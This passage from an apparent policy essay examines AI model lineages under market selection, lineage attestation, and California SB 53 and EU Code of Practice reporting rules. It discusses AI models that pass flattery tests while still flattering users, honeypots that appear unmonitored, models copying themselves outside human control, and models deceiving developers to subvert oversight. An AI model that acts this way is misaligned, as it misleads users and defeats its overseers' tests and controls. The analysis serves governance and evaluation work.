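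Records can also be missing or false. About a third of the models on Hugging Face have no model card, the document that describes a model and its risks, and the cards tend to get shorter from parent to child, so records may be poorest for the latest generations. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a way to check a claimed family relationship by examining the models themselves. For language models, its researchers collected 1,500 answers per model, five to each of 300 prompts drawn equally from six datasets. They tested the method on public descendants of Llama and Qwen models, including merged ones. This kind of check could support records about weights, but it wouldn't show whether one company's prompt descends from another's.

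The last problem gets worse as developers rely more on the indicators. If they copy only the models that score low on a flattery test, they may favor models that pass the test but still flatter, like Lo and Zhao's "display" type. The measured covariance between flattery and growth could then turn negative while real flattery spreads.

One safeguard is to keep a second, private test that has no influence on which models people copy. Suppose a lineage's score, where lower is better, falls from 0.40 to 0.20 on the public test but only from 0.40 to 0.38 on the private one. Most of the apparent improvement is then specific to the public test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also suggests "honeypots", test situations that appear unmonitored to the agent. Evaluators would have to keep changing them, because a honeypot that affects release decisions also selects for models that pass it.

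### What current rules track

Rana and Singh wrote in July 2026 that many governance frameworks focus on intended use, capability, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They consider this necessary, but they don't think it can identify when an AI system has become a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. The main rules for advanced AI in California and the European Union largely support their view.

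California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI policy (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The list doesn't include lineages, successors or the relation between a trait and growth in use. A company that only writes prompts for somebody else's model, like the customer-service company, isn't a frontier developer under the law.

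The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a *single* incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That definition suits a cyberattack better than harm spread by selection. If a harmful trait spread to 200,000 companies and cost each of them $10,000, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

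Developers may also not have to report an AI that quietly copies itself to another computer, outside human control. They must report the unauthorized removal of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

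California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. Its reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the form to ask for the parent model or the number of copies. The office must publish annual summaries from January 2027, so there is no annual series to examine as of early December 2026. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so outsiders will find it hard to connect incidents to model lineages.

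The European rules come closer. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that the Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025 and that the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, including loss of control. They must also consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

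Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on safety frameworks. It applies to models rather than AI systems, but it calls for developers to consider the software around a model, as far as they can foresee it. It also commits them to monitoring models after release and running lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points. Its example triggers include elapsed time, training compute and user access. They don't include a change in how common a trait is across many models, but a developer could add that.

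The Code also notes that information about the events leading up to a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of the incident. It therefore calls for keeping records in advance, and lineage records would serve that purpose well.

Company frameworks may go further than either set of rules requires, and a developer could already calculate some of the five quantities from its own data. But a single developer can't calculate the covariance between flattery and growth for a whole market, because it doesn't know how much people use its rivals' models. A regulator could collect these figures confidentially and publish only the result. It could also require incident reports to include the version involved, its parent, and the number of copies in use. Developers would have to supply the same information for versions without incidents, because otherwise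 nobody could tell from the register whether lineages with more incidents were growing faster than the rest.
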